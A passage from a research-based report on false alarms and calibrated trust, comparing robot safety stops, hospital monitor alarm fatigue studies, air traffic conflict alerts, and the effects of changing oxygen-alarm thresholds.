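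A third experiment raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds, and still only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. A fourth experiment increased the workload by adding another task, and showed that the benefit did depend on workload.

These results count against the idea that false alarms by themselves make people stop listening, since students ignored alarms in one experiment but carefully checked equally unreliable ones in the next. The results fit sensible discounting better, but not perfectly. When 90% of alarms were right, students often accepted the 10% risk of reworking a good container. But when 10% were right, they almost never accepted a 10% risk of letting a bad one through, although the points were the same. They seem to have considered misses worse.

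The results also don't rule out a lasting loss of credibility, because nobody repaired the alarm partway through and measured whether compliance recovered. The same test would be useful for robots. Engineers could fix a faulty sensor, tell the workers, and see whether they start checking stops at once or only after weeks of experience.

Explaining the alternative to probability matching, which is always picking the likelier option, might help to identify matchers. In *Intuition versus deliberation* terms, matching is a quick response that thought can correct. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that matching persisted with money at stake, but that many matchers rated the alternative as better once they had read a description of it. A worker who heeds a random third of the stops might change after such an explanation, but one who ignores them all because checking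 costs a bonus probably won't.

### How to measure calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Their term "resolution" describes how finely trust follows differences in capability, and "functional specificity" describes whether people trust each part of a system separately.

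For a robot that stops, a simple measure is to compare the heeding rate with the predictive value for each type of stop. Suppose an arm has made 1,000 stops in a month, and a review of the video shows which were right:

| Type of stop | Stops | Right | Predictive value | Heeded | Heeding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person too close | 900 | 45 | 5% | 135 | 15% |
| Contact | 100 | 60 | 60% | 15 | 15% |
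| All | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 150 | 15% |

Overall, the workers seem to trust the stops slightly too much, but they trust the contact stops far too little because they treat both types alike. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has poor resolution. Graded warnings or a different sound for each type of stop might help.

Even if the share of stops that workers heed equals the share that are right, they may not be heeding the right ones. If 100 of 1,000 stops are right and workers heed 100, they may have picked out exactly the right ones, or chosen at random and overridden about 90 of the right ones. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms were true, and students accepted about 67% of its alarms. They accepted nearly all the true alarms and rejected most of the false ones, although the overall rates alone would suggest mild overtrust. The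 heeding rate should therefore be measured separately for right and false stops wherever someone can tell them apart afterwards.

The robot's log alone won't be enough to tell whether a worker checked for people before restarting the arm, because the worker presses the same button either way. Observers would have to record that check as well.

It also helps to ask people how often they think the robot is right. Manzey and colleagues asked students this about the alarms after the practice round, and most estimates were close to the truth. The students who later ignored the alarms already knew roughly how reliable they were, so showing them better statistics would have changed little.

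It is harder to measure whether workers trust the arm appropriately when it does not stop, because there is no event to count. Researchers could film how often workers glance at the arm before reaching past it, and compare this with how often the arm misses a hazard. The two percentages need not be equal, because an injury is much worse than an unnecessary glance.

### Accurate distrust can be dangerous

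A worker who believes that 2% of the strict arm's stops are right has perfectly calibrated trust. If the worker therefore restarts the arm every time without looking, 98% of the restarts will be harmless, but over 10,000 movements the worker will override all ten or so correct stops. Heeding a random 2% of stops to match that rate would hardly help, because the worker would still override nearly all of the correct ones.

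It is a mistake to conclude that stops aren't worth checking because they are rarely right. With M at 1,000F, a 2% chance that a stop is right is still about twenty times the chance needed to make it worth heeding. If checking always reveals the hazard and lets the worker prevent the harm, each check is worth up to 20F. The pause before the restart won't by itself protect a trapped hand or a colleague who hasn't noticed the arm.

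At about 510 stops per 10,000 movements, checking each stop for five seconds takes more than 40 minutes of a worker's shift, while an injury from an ignored stop may happen to someone else. Ignoring the stops can therefore be in the worker's interest and still be bad for safety. Manzey and colleagues similarly describe ignoring alarms as possibly rational, "albeit not with respect to safety".

The worker's beliefs are already accurate, so correcting them can't solve this. The employer could make checks quicker, allow time for them or raise the predictive value.

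### Treating silence as proof of safety

If a robot rarely stops, people may trust it too much and fail to intervene when it malfunctions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Suppose a worker who keeps watching the example arm, set to the loose threshold, avoids eight in ten of the hazards the arm misses. Injuries would then be 0.2 per 10,000 movements, rising to 1 if the worker stops watching because the arm is silent. Here too, the worker would be right to believe that silence nearly always means there is no hazard, and the mistake is again to treat a small chance of serious harm as zero.

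Silence is also evidence only about hazards the robot can detect. A distance sensor may be very good at finding people but give no information about a sharp edge on the part the arm is carrying. Functional specificity matters here because a worker who trusts "the robot" as a whole may assume it would stop for anything dangerous.

The laboratory evidence is less worrying on this point, but it doesn't apply well to people working with robots. Students with Dixon's miss-prone aid accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. In the second chemical-plant experiment, students checked green-lit containers noticeably more often when the green light was right 93% of the time instead of 98%. These students saw many misses or had just practised with feedback on every one. A worker may spend months beside a robot without seeing it miss anything, and so has far less chance to learn that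 it can.

### Errors that people understand

Some errors damage people's opinion of a robot more than others. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants image sequences of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone that a simulated AI had supposedly detected. Each of three experiments had 33 participants, who rated the AI from 0 to 100.

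Participants gave the AI an average rating of 95 for perfect detection. The average fell to 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see or recognise, and to 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. Participants were somewhat more lenient when the error was understandable, but most of the penalty came from missing anyone at all. The missed person's location affected ratings most. When the AI missed harder-to-see people, ratings fell to 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train, but stayed at 82 if they were far away and clear of its path. Müller had told participants that the AI couldn't judge danger, but they still rated it as though it should.

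False alarms, such as highlighting a safety vest or a poster, scored 79 in the second experiment, while misses scored 65. This may not contradict the finding that false alarms do more damage, because participants were judging pictures in which both kinds of error were plainly visible, and no false alarm interrupted their work. A train driver who has to brake for a poster several times a day might rate the system differently, and the driver's response to its warnings might not match that rating.

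Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated failures by a physical robot. The robot solved six puzzles with each of 54 participants and failed during three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grasp one. Some participants saw the same failure three times and others saw all three kinds. After a failure, the robot carried on without comment, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised, correcting it where there was something to correct.

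The freeze is the closest of the three failures to a false stop, although the robot resumed by itself. Participants who saw all three rated it the least serious, and one described it as "processing time". Acknowledging a failed grasp or a misplaced piece raised trust, but acknowledging a freeze made no reliable difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people may already tolerate short pauses, and that calling one a failure might draw attention to it. An apology also gives the person nothing to act on. A robot that reported what triggered a stop would let the worker check whether the danger was real, but this experiment didn't test such reports.

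Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure, then showed no clear further decline. Trust did not differ significantly between participants who saw the same failure repeated and those who saw a mixture, though the second group rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure. These results give little support to the idea that each further failure reduces trust, but participants saw only three failures in half an hour, and only six people saw three freezes. Trust may fall further when a worker's robot arm halts fifty times in a shift.

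## Do false alarms make people respond more slowly?

The evidence from real workplaces is mixed. If false alarms slow people down, the effect should be much clearer in hospitals than in a half-hour experiment, because an intensive-care nurse can hear more than a hundred alarms a shift, most of them needless, for years. Many hospital staff take the effect for granted and call it alarm fatigue. Researchers who filmed nurses found slower responses after many needless alarms, but the effect disappeared when the same group filmed for longer and accounted for other causes of delay. Air traffic controllers don't seem to slow down either, although almost half of their alerts may be false.

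### What people mean by alarm fatigue

Michels and colleagues hoped to find a common definition of alarm fatigue in the 32 publications they reviewed, but many described it only loosely or not at all. They therefore wrote their own working definition, in which staff who keep hearing frequent or needless alarms become overloaded and strained and gradually react less to them, which makes late or inadequate responses more likely.

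That definition combines a cause (many alarms), a state of mind (overload and strain) and an effect (slow responses). This makes the idea hard to test, because anyone who calls a slow response "alarm fatigue" has already assumed its cause. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that was widely reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had given several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they concluded had contributed to the death. They may have been right, but nurses who were busy with another patient or out of earshot wouldn't have recalled the alarms either.

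Researchers also measure different things and call them all alarm fatigue. Michels and colleagues counted 27 methods, of which 16 were questionnaires and only six were based on observation or direct measurement. Nurses who feel worn out by alarms don't necessarily answer them more slowly than nurses who feel fine. These differences in measurement may be one reason studies disagree on whether experienced staff have more or less alarm fatigue.

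Some researchers prefer the term "alarm burden", but its meaning varies. *Alarm Fatigue Better or Worse?* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2024) describes a survey of alarm burden among almost 4,000 nurses in New York and Illinois, with questions ranging from feeling overwhelmed by alarms to not responding to them. Drew and colleagues use the term for the number of audible alarms per bed per day.

Here, alarm fatigue means slower or missed responses that people attribute to many alarms requiring no action. To test this explanation, researchers have to measure the alarms and the responses separately and rule out other reasons for delay.

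### How often hospital alarms are false

The number of needless alarms is well documented. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

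Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms that indicated one of six serious heart rhythm disturbances, comparing each alarm with the patient's other signals. For example, they counted an alarm as false if it indicated that the heart had stopped but the blood pressure trace showed the heart still pumping. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. A patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm of this kind.

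Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% (all but about 12) were for episodes too short to need treatment. In the terms used for robots, the false alarms (88.8%) correspond to invalid stops, and the true alarms for short episodes correspond to nuisance stops.

Drew and colleagues recorded the alarms but not how the nurses responded, so their figures show how much exposure there is without establishing whether it slows anyone down.

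### Slower responses after many needless alarms

The children's hospital study that supplied the distinction between valid and actionable alarms, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, mainly examined this question. Bonafide and colleagues used up to six small cameras per room to film 36 nurses caring for 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. They recorded 5,070 alarms over 210 hours.

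Researchers timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm that might be critical. They used only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient's monitor in the previous two hours. This required two hours of earlier recording, which left only 647 alarms for the main analysis.

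| Unit and non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Alarms analysed | Modelled response time, minutes (95% interval) | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
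| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In the model, response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest and highest exposure groups. Response times in the two higher groups differed significantly from those in the lowest group but not from each other, and the highest-exposure groups contained few alarms.

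The waiting times on the ward don't fit the model's assumption that exposure stretches them all by the same factor. Nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes when exposure was highest, slightly faster than when it was lowest. But the wait for the slowest quarter rose from at least 18 minutes to almost an hour. General weariness would presumably delay nearly every response, so this pattern looks more like nurses deciding that certain alarms can wait. With 58 alarms, though, it could also come from a handful of patients.

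The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, including how busy the nurses were and how ill the children. Bonafide and colleagues therefore describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue and don't claim to have shown that the alarms caused the delay. They also filmed only on weekdays during the day. (Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.)

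### A larger study finds no such effect

The same group published a larger study in 2017, which Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* summarises. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one medical unit for 551 hours. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. With more data, Bonafide and colleagues could include several possible causes of delay in one model, and in that model non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no detectable effect on response time.

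Other factors made a large difference:

| | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal arrhythmia: 1.2 min | Other conditions: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Earlier alarms from the patient | Some had needed intervention: 5.5 min | None had: 10.7 min |
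| Patient's care | Complex care service: 5.3 min | Other: 11.1 min |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |

Any of these factors could produce the 2015 pattern if it tended to occur alongside frequent alarms. For example, suppose nurses average 6.3 minutes to respond without family in the room and 11.7 minutes with them, however many alarms they have heard. Suppose also that family members are present for 20% of the alarms from quiet monitors and 80% of those from noisy ones, perhaps because a parent who picks up a baby disturbs the sensors. Average response times would then be 7.4 minutes for quiet monitors and 10.6 for noisy ones. This 3.2-minute difference would account for most of the gap between the ward's lowest and middle groups in 2015, without any alarm fatigue.

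The 2017 result is the better evidence because it takes such explanations into account, but it doesn't prove that recent alarms have no effect. The study covered only one unit in one hospital, and it didn't include intensive care, where the 2015 study found the steepest rise.

Two hours may also be too short a period to look at. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, who include Bonafide, treat recent non-actionable alarms as a stand-in for acute alarm fatigue only in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports the group's view that chronic fatigue, built up over time, may matter more. That would fit the finding that nurses in their first year responded in half the time that more experienced nurses took. But new nurses may also hurry because they can't yet tell which alarms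 are safe to leave. Researchers would have to follow the same nurses for years to separate the two explanations.

A chronic effect would also be hard to reverse quickly. One hospital cut its alarms by more than 70%, but response times were no better four months later, according to Medical Xpress (2017). This result is equally consistent with a lasting loss of responsiveness and with the number of alarms never having caused the delay.

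### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

The nurses' median response time was about ten minutes, but nearly all of those alarms needed no response. For the actionable ones, nurses arrived in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital takes this as a sign that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered.

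That figure warrants slight caution. In the 2015 study, whether an alarm counted as actionable depended partly on what staff did about it. If the 2017 study used the same rule, a nurse who arrived quickly may have been more likely to find something to treat, while a problem that went away before anyone came might not have counted. With only 50 actionable alarms, one or two very late responses would also have changed the average considerably.

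Still, nurses don't treat all alarms alike. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening problem. For instance, a nurse may feel able to wait if a parent is in the room and can call for help. An alarm is more believable if the patient needed treatment after an earlier one.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, looked for rules of thumb in how nurses respond to alarms in a Dutch neonatal intensive-care unit where every infant has a private room. They monitored ten infants for 2,369 hours, using a camera that took a picture every five seconds, and logged 5,967 critical alarms. The alarms also went to a handheld device each nurse carried. When an alarm went off with no nurse in the room, a nurse arrived within 90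 seconds only 26% of the time.

The odds of a response within 90 seconds were about 1.5 times as high for a slow-heartbeat alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm, and about a third as high for a ventilator alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm. The odds of a response also rose 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds, so a nurse who waited a moment could rule out many of them without getting up.

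Nurses also responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. The number of alarms by itself explains little of the difference. When no nurse was present, the infant with the fewest alarms (75) got a response within 90 seconds about 10% of the time, and the infant with the most (1,573) about 17% of the time. The highest share, about 48%, was for an infant with sepsis, a serious infection, who had 517 alarms. Ten infants are too few to establish a rule, but in this group more alarms don't seem to go with slower responses.

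In a questionnaire, 56 nurses from the unit described a similar approach. Most considered critical alarms relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. They said they usually checked the handheld device first and considered the infant's history. Many said they responded faster when parents were present, whereas the nurses filmed in Philadelphia responded more slowly. Nurses may misjudge their own behaviour, or parents may have a different effect in a unit for fragile newborns.

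### Small delays in busy emergency departments

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy hours delayed nurses' responses to minor alarms much more than to serious ones, as we would expect if nurses sort alarms by urgency. The study covered three Swedish emergency departments, where monitors gave 396,011 alarms in two months. About 85% were technical, meaning the monitor had lost a signal, often because of a loose sensor. The two larger departments averaged an alarm every 30 seconds.

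Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The median for high-severity alarms rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour, while the median for low-severity alarms rose by one second for every 4.8. At those rates, 100 more alarms per hour would be associated with an increase of less than a second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

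Even these small delays may have another cause, because hours with many alarms usually have many patients too. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. And they measured how long someone took to confirm the alarm on the monitor, which doesn't show whether that person examined the patient.

In interviews, staff gave a less reassuring account. One nurse cited the boy who cried wolf, saying that after enough alarms about nothing, people assume the next one is nothing too. Others thought colleagues still reacted fast to the most serious alarms, as the measurements suggest. Several of the 20 people interviewed gave reasons for slow responses that had little to do with whether staff believed the alarm: they were busy, they were too far from the monitor, or the whole team shared responsibility for alarms and each person assumed someone else would go.

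### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Conflict alerts warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may be about to come closer than the rules allow. After several aircraft collisions, investigators partly blamed controllers who no longer believed these alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* by examining recorded flight tracks around 495 alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% at individual centres.

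Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers responded more slowly. They concluded that there was no cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them later. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on much the same data, also found no link between a centre's false alerts and aircraft coming too close to each other. However, the comparison covered only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect.

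Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert began. The US Federal Aviation Administration had seen the same thing when it matched alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) reports that controllers at centres handling traffic between airports gave no response to 62% of conflict alerts. When controllers at these centres or nearer to airports did act on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. An unanswered alert in this setting often meant that the controller had already solved the problem, or that it had resolved without action. Almost a third of the alerts at these centres lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have taken effect.

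Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, far more than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false. The higher figure includes alerts about real conflicts that the controller already knew about. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many needless alerts could desensitise controllers. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts they examined ended in an operational error, the agency's term for controllers letting aircraft get too close, but the sample is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if one alert in 1,000 led to an error, a sample of this size would contain none about a fifth of the time. The agency had asked for the study because of several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

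In a laboratory study by Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, student pilots complied less with a similar alert as it became more prone to false alarms. But the students were busy with a separate flying task, whereas watching aircraft is a controller's main job. A controller who has been following two aircraft on radar can judge an alert about them almost at once.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports a more extreme case from West Africa, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts reviewed from an 11-month period were false. In most cases the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because its radar and satellite-based positions didn't match. Of 26 controllers, 73% said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply suppressed it.

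These controllers received only about one alert a day, which suggests people may dismiss an alert because it is almost always wrong, even when it rarely interrupts them. No incident followed, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate tools for spotting conflicts early. The survey relied on controllers' own accounts of what they did and did not record how they treated the two alerts that were real.

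### When people are likely to slow down

These studies suggest that false alarms matter most when people have no easy way to check them. Controllers can check an alarm on a radar screen, and the Dutch nurses could use handheld devices. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, the text message to a nurse's phone contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse who wanted to know more might have had to go and look. Even among controllers, compliance was lower for conflicts that were hard to visualise. The students in the simulated chemical plant ignored unreliable alarms when they couldn't inspect a container, but checked nearly all of them when they could.

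A worker beside a robot arm can usually check a stop by looking. Someone who supervises dozens of warehouse robots from a control room may have to find the right camera first, and could much sooner begin restarting robots without checking.

Response times also varied with workload in the 2017 study. Nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two, and responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. Factory workers given more robot arms to look after might therefore check less carefully, even if the robots make no more false stops than before.

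People also respond better when they have information beyond the alarm itself. Nurses can tell a lethal arrhythmia from a loose sensor, and they know which child was in trouble an hour ago. If a robot shows the same code for a hand in its path and dust on its lens, the worker has no such information to help decide which stops to check more closely.

A nurse who loses confidence in a hospital monitor can leave its alarm unanswered and get on with other work, so the lost confidence shows up as delay. But a stopped robot arm holds up production until somebody restarts it, which gives the worker a reason to respond quickly whether or not they believe the stop was necessary. This changes how to measure the effect of false alarms, because in a factory the worrying response may be the fastest one, from a worker who presses the restart button without looking.

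## What happened when hospitals changed their alarm thresholds

Hospitals that loosen the limits on their monitors often get far fewer alarms. Researchers know much less about whether staff then respond better to the remaining alarms or miss more patients who are getting worse. Low blood oxygen is a good running example because it sets off more alarms than almost anything else, and most of the studies count those alarms.

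A pulse oximeter is a small sensor, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in a patient's blood that is carrying oxygen. Hospitals call this percentage SpO2. *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring of general care* (McGrath, Perreard and colleagues, 2022) reports an average SpO2 of 94.6% on eight ordinary hospital wards. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) gives a reading below 90% for at least a minute as an example of a drop that matters. Many monitors sound as soon as the reading falls below 90%, though it can dip for a few seconds just because the patient moved a hand.

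### Four ways to change an alarm

The most direct change is to lower the oxygen saturation limit itself. When the limit drops from 90% to 88%, the alarm no longer sounds for the shallowest dips.

A hospital can also add a delay, so that the reading has to stay below the limit for, say, 15 seconds before the alarm sounds. That screens out brief dips, such as those from a moving hand, but every real alarm comes 15 seconds later. Suppose a patient's oxygen falls by one point every 10 seconds. With a limit of 88% and no delay, the alarm sounds as the reading falls below 88%. With a limit of 80% and a 15-second delay, it sounds 95 seconds later, or never if the reading levels off at 82%.

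Conditional logic makes the alarm depend on more than one piece of information. For instance, a heart monitor that loses the heart's electrical signal can check the oximeter for a pulse before sounding a cardiac arrest alarm. An oxygen alarm can require a shallow dip to last longer than a deep one before it sounds.

Hospitals also decide who may adjust the alarm settings for a particular patient. Someone with chronic lung disease may have a normal oxygen saturation of 88%, which would set off a 90% alarm all day. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, suggest that a clinician might lower that patient's limit to 80% if that is when they would intervene. They add that many hospitals prohibit this without a physician's order or two nurses' signatures.

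Adjusting alarms for individual patients could make a large difference because a few patients cause most of the alarms. In the intensive-care records that Lansdowne and colleagues examined, 10% of patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate at an oxygen limit of 90% with a 15-second delay. Somebody would have to keep revisiting the settings, though, because most patients had some periods with many alarms and others with few or none. At the same limit and delay, 61% of all three-hour periods had no oxygen alarm.

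### Recalculating alarms from old readings

The largest reductions come from studies that estimated the effect of new settings from recorded data, without changing alarms on a ward. McGrath and colleagues took four months of second-by-second readings from 4,744 hospital stays, over 150,000 hours in all, and calculated how many alarms different settings would have produced. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of the oxygen alarms, and adding a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest, leaving three or four of every 100 original alarms.

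| Oxygen limit and delay | Oxygen alarms per patient per monitored day | Oxygen and pulse alarms one nurse hears in a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, no delay | 148.3 | 789 |
| 88%, no delay | 74.1 | 185 |
| 80%, 15 seconds | 2.5 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the nurse is within earshot of ten patients. (The pulse limits were also tighter in the first row, which accounts for part of the difference.)

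McGrath and colleagues recommend the widest settings for general wards, where each nurse has several patients and the aim is to catch life-threatening deterioration. Even so, 80% is a very low limit. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* cites a survey in which the average limit anaesthesiologists considered reasonable was 88%.

Welch reports in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* that much smaller changes remove most alarms. Welch was a vice president of Masimo, which makes pulse oximeters, and used 32 million readings from Masimo systems on surgical wards in 10 hospitals. At one reading per second, that is about 8,900 hours. Lowering the oxygen saturation alarm limit from 90% to 88% cut alarms by 45%. Adding a 15-second delay at the 90% limit cut them by 70%, and doing both cut them by about 85%.

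Masimo sells monitors, so it has an interest in showing that their alarms are manageable. McGrath has consulted for Masimo, and the company's agreement with the hospital helped pay for the work. But the arithmetic is simple, and other researchers get similar results. Lansdowne and colleagues, who worked for the US Food and Drug Administration, found that lowering the threshold from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds would have cut alarms by 62%.

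Old readings can still mislead because staff were responding to the old alarm limit. On a ward where the alarm sounds at 90%, a nurse may give oxygen before the patient reaches 85%, so the recording suggests fewer alarms at a limit of 85% than the ward would get by using it. McGrath and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their wards already used a limit of 80%. But they left out the 30% of oxygen records in which staff had changed the default settings, and those may include the patients who set off the most alarms.

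It is also hard to estimate the effect of a new limit from only a log of past alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that an 88% limit and a 10-second delay might together remove 55% of low-oxygen alarms, but describes such figures as "hypothetical maximums". The log shows that a reading fell below 90%, but not whether it then fell below 88%, which would have set off the new alarm too.

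These recalculations can't show whether the missing alarms mattered, because the researchers didn't know which dips had needed treatment. Welch acknowledges this and lets clinicians decide whether a long spell between 85% and 90% calls for action.

Welch points to one ward where patients seemed to benefit. An orthopaedic ward at Dartmouth-Hitchcock, the hospital where McGrath works, introduced a monitoring system with an 80% limit and a 15-second delay. Calls to the emergency response team fell by 68% from the year before, and transfers to intensive care fell by 50%. But the ward introduced the whole system at once, including pagers that sent each alarm to the assigned nurse, so the result suggests that such a system can help patients but doesn't show that 80% is safer than 88%.

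### Changing alarms on a working ward

A recalculation changes only the settings, but on a working ward the patients also change from month to month and staff can undo the new settings.

Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*, changed the default alarm settings in a 20-bed intensive-care unit in Texas and gave all the nurses extra training on the monitors. Over the next ten weeks, alarms fell from 88 to 59 per patient per day. About nine-tenths of that drop came from alarms the team had switched off, mostly for patterns of extra heartbeats. One of the disabled alarms sounded more often after the change than before, apparently because some nurses had turned it back on.

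Oxygen alarms didn't fall (9.6 per patient per day before and 10.0 after). The team had kept the same limit and set the monitors to average each reading over 10 seconds. Averaging smooths out some brief dips, but a short, deep dip can still pull the average below the limit. Welch had found that modest changes in averaging have little effect on alarms compared with changing the limit or adding a delay.

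The nurses' opinions barely changed. Of the 24 who completed both surveys, 21 agreed beforehand that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to turn alarms off inappropriately, and 22 agreed afterwards. Half still wanted more training. A survey of 24 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and 59 alarms per patient per day may still have felt like a lot.

A children's hospital at Stanford got a larger reduction with conditional logic, which Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, tested in an intensive-care unit and a heart unit. The deeper the drop in oxygen, the shorter the delay. An earlier poster, Yang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, gives the steps:

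| Oxygen reading | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 80–89% | 60 seconds |
| 70–79% | 30 seconds |
| 60–69% | 15 seconds |
| Below 60% | None |

Children whose heart defects keep their oxygen low had separate settings. The rule in the table filters out brief dips but still triggers an alarm when a child stays at 82% for a minute. With a plain limit of 80%, the monitor would stay silent.

The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the heart unit, and was still down two years later. According to the poster, oxygen alarms fell from an average of 10.3 to 2.9 per patient per day in intensive care and from 16.9 to 6.0 in the heart unit. The hospital had also loosened the alarms for breathing rate and extra heartbeats, so the fall in total alarms wasn't due to the oxygen rule alone.

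Families reported more alarms and worse sleep in the second period, even though the monitors recorded far fewer alarms, but nurses said they were better able to respond. Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the families' reports is that the patients may have differed, since the first count was in summer 2019 and the second in autumn 2020, during the pandemic.

Widening the default limits can also reduce alarms. When Berg, Johnson and Nyberg did this at another children's hospital, they found fewer oxygen alarms, particularly at readings of 88% or above, which they classed as needing no action.

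### Letting nurses set the limits

In most Israeli hospitals, physicians have set the alarm limits. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) studied two intensive-care units in Ashdod that trained nurses to set the limits. Pairs of nursing students watched each unit for half an hour at a time and recorded whether anyone reacted to an alarm, even if only by glancing towards the monitor.

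Staff in the children's unit reacted to 65% of monitor alarms before the change and 69% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract gives an unchanged rate of 50% for the adult unit, but the detailed results show a statistically significant fall, from 64% of 117 alarms to 45% of 78.

Staff also glanced at monitors more often and went to the bedside less. Ron and colleagues interpret this as better prioritising, but it could also mean staff were paying less attention. Knowing how ill the patients were might have helped settle the question, but the observers didn't record it.

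The nurses in the adult unit may hardly have used their new authority. Only 17% said afterwards that they regularly set limits themselves, up from 10% before. In the children's unit, 50% said so afterwards. The second round of observations also came about a year and a half after the first, and a war had begun in between. The fall in the adult unit is therefore weak evidence that giving nurses control does harm, but the study also provides little evidence that it makes staff respond to more alarms.

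### Would these studies have detected a missed patient?

The main studies differ in what they measured:

| Study | Number of alarms | Staff responses | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Recalculated | Not measured | Not measured |
| Welch | Recalculated | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lansdowne and colleagues | Recalculated | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sowan and colleagues | Counted on the ward | Nurses' opinions only | Not measured |
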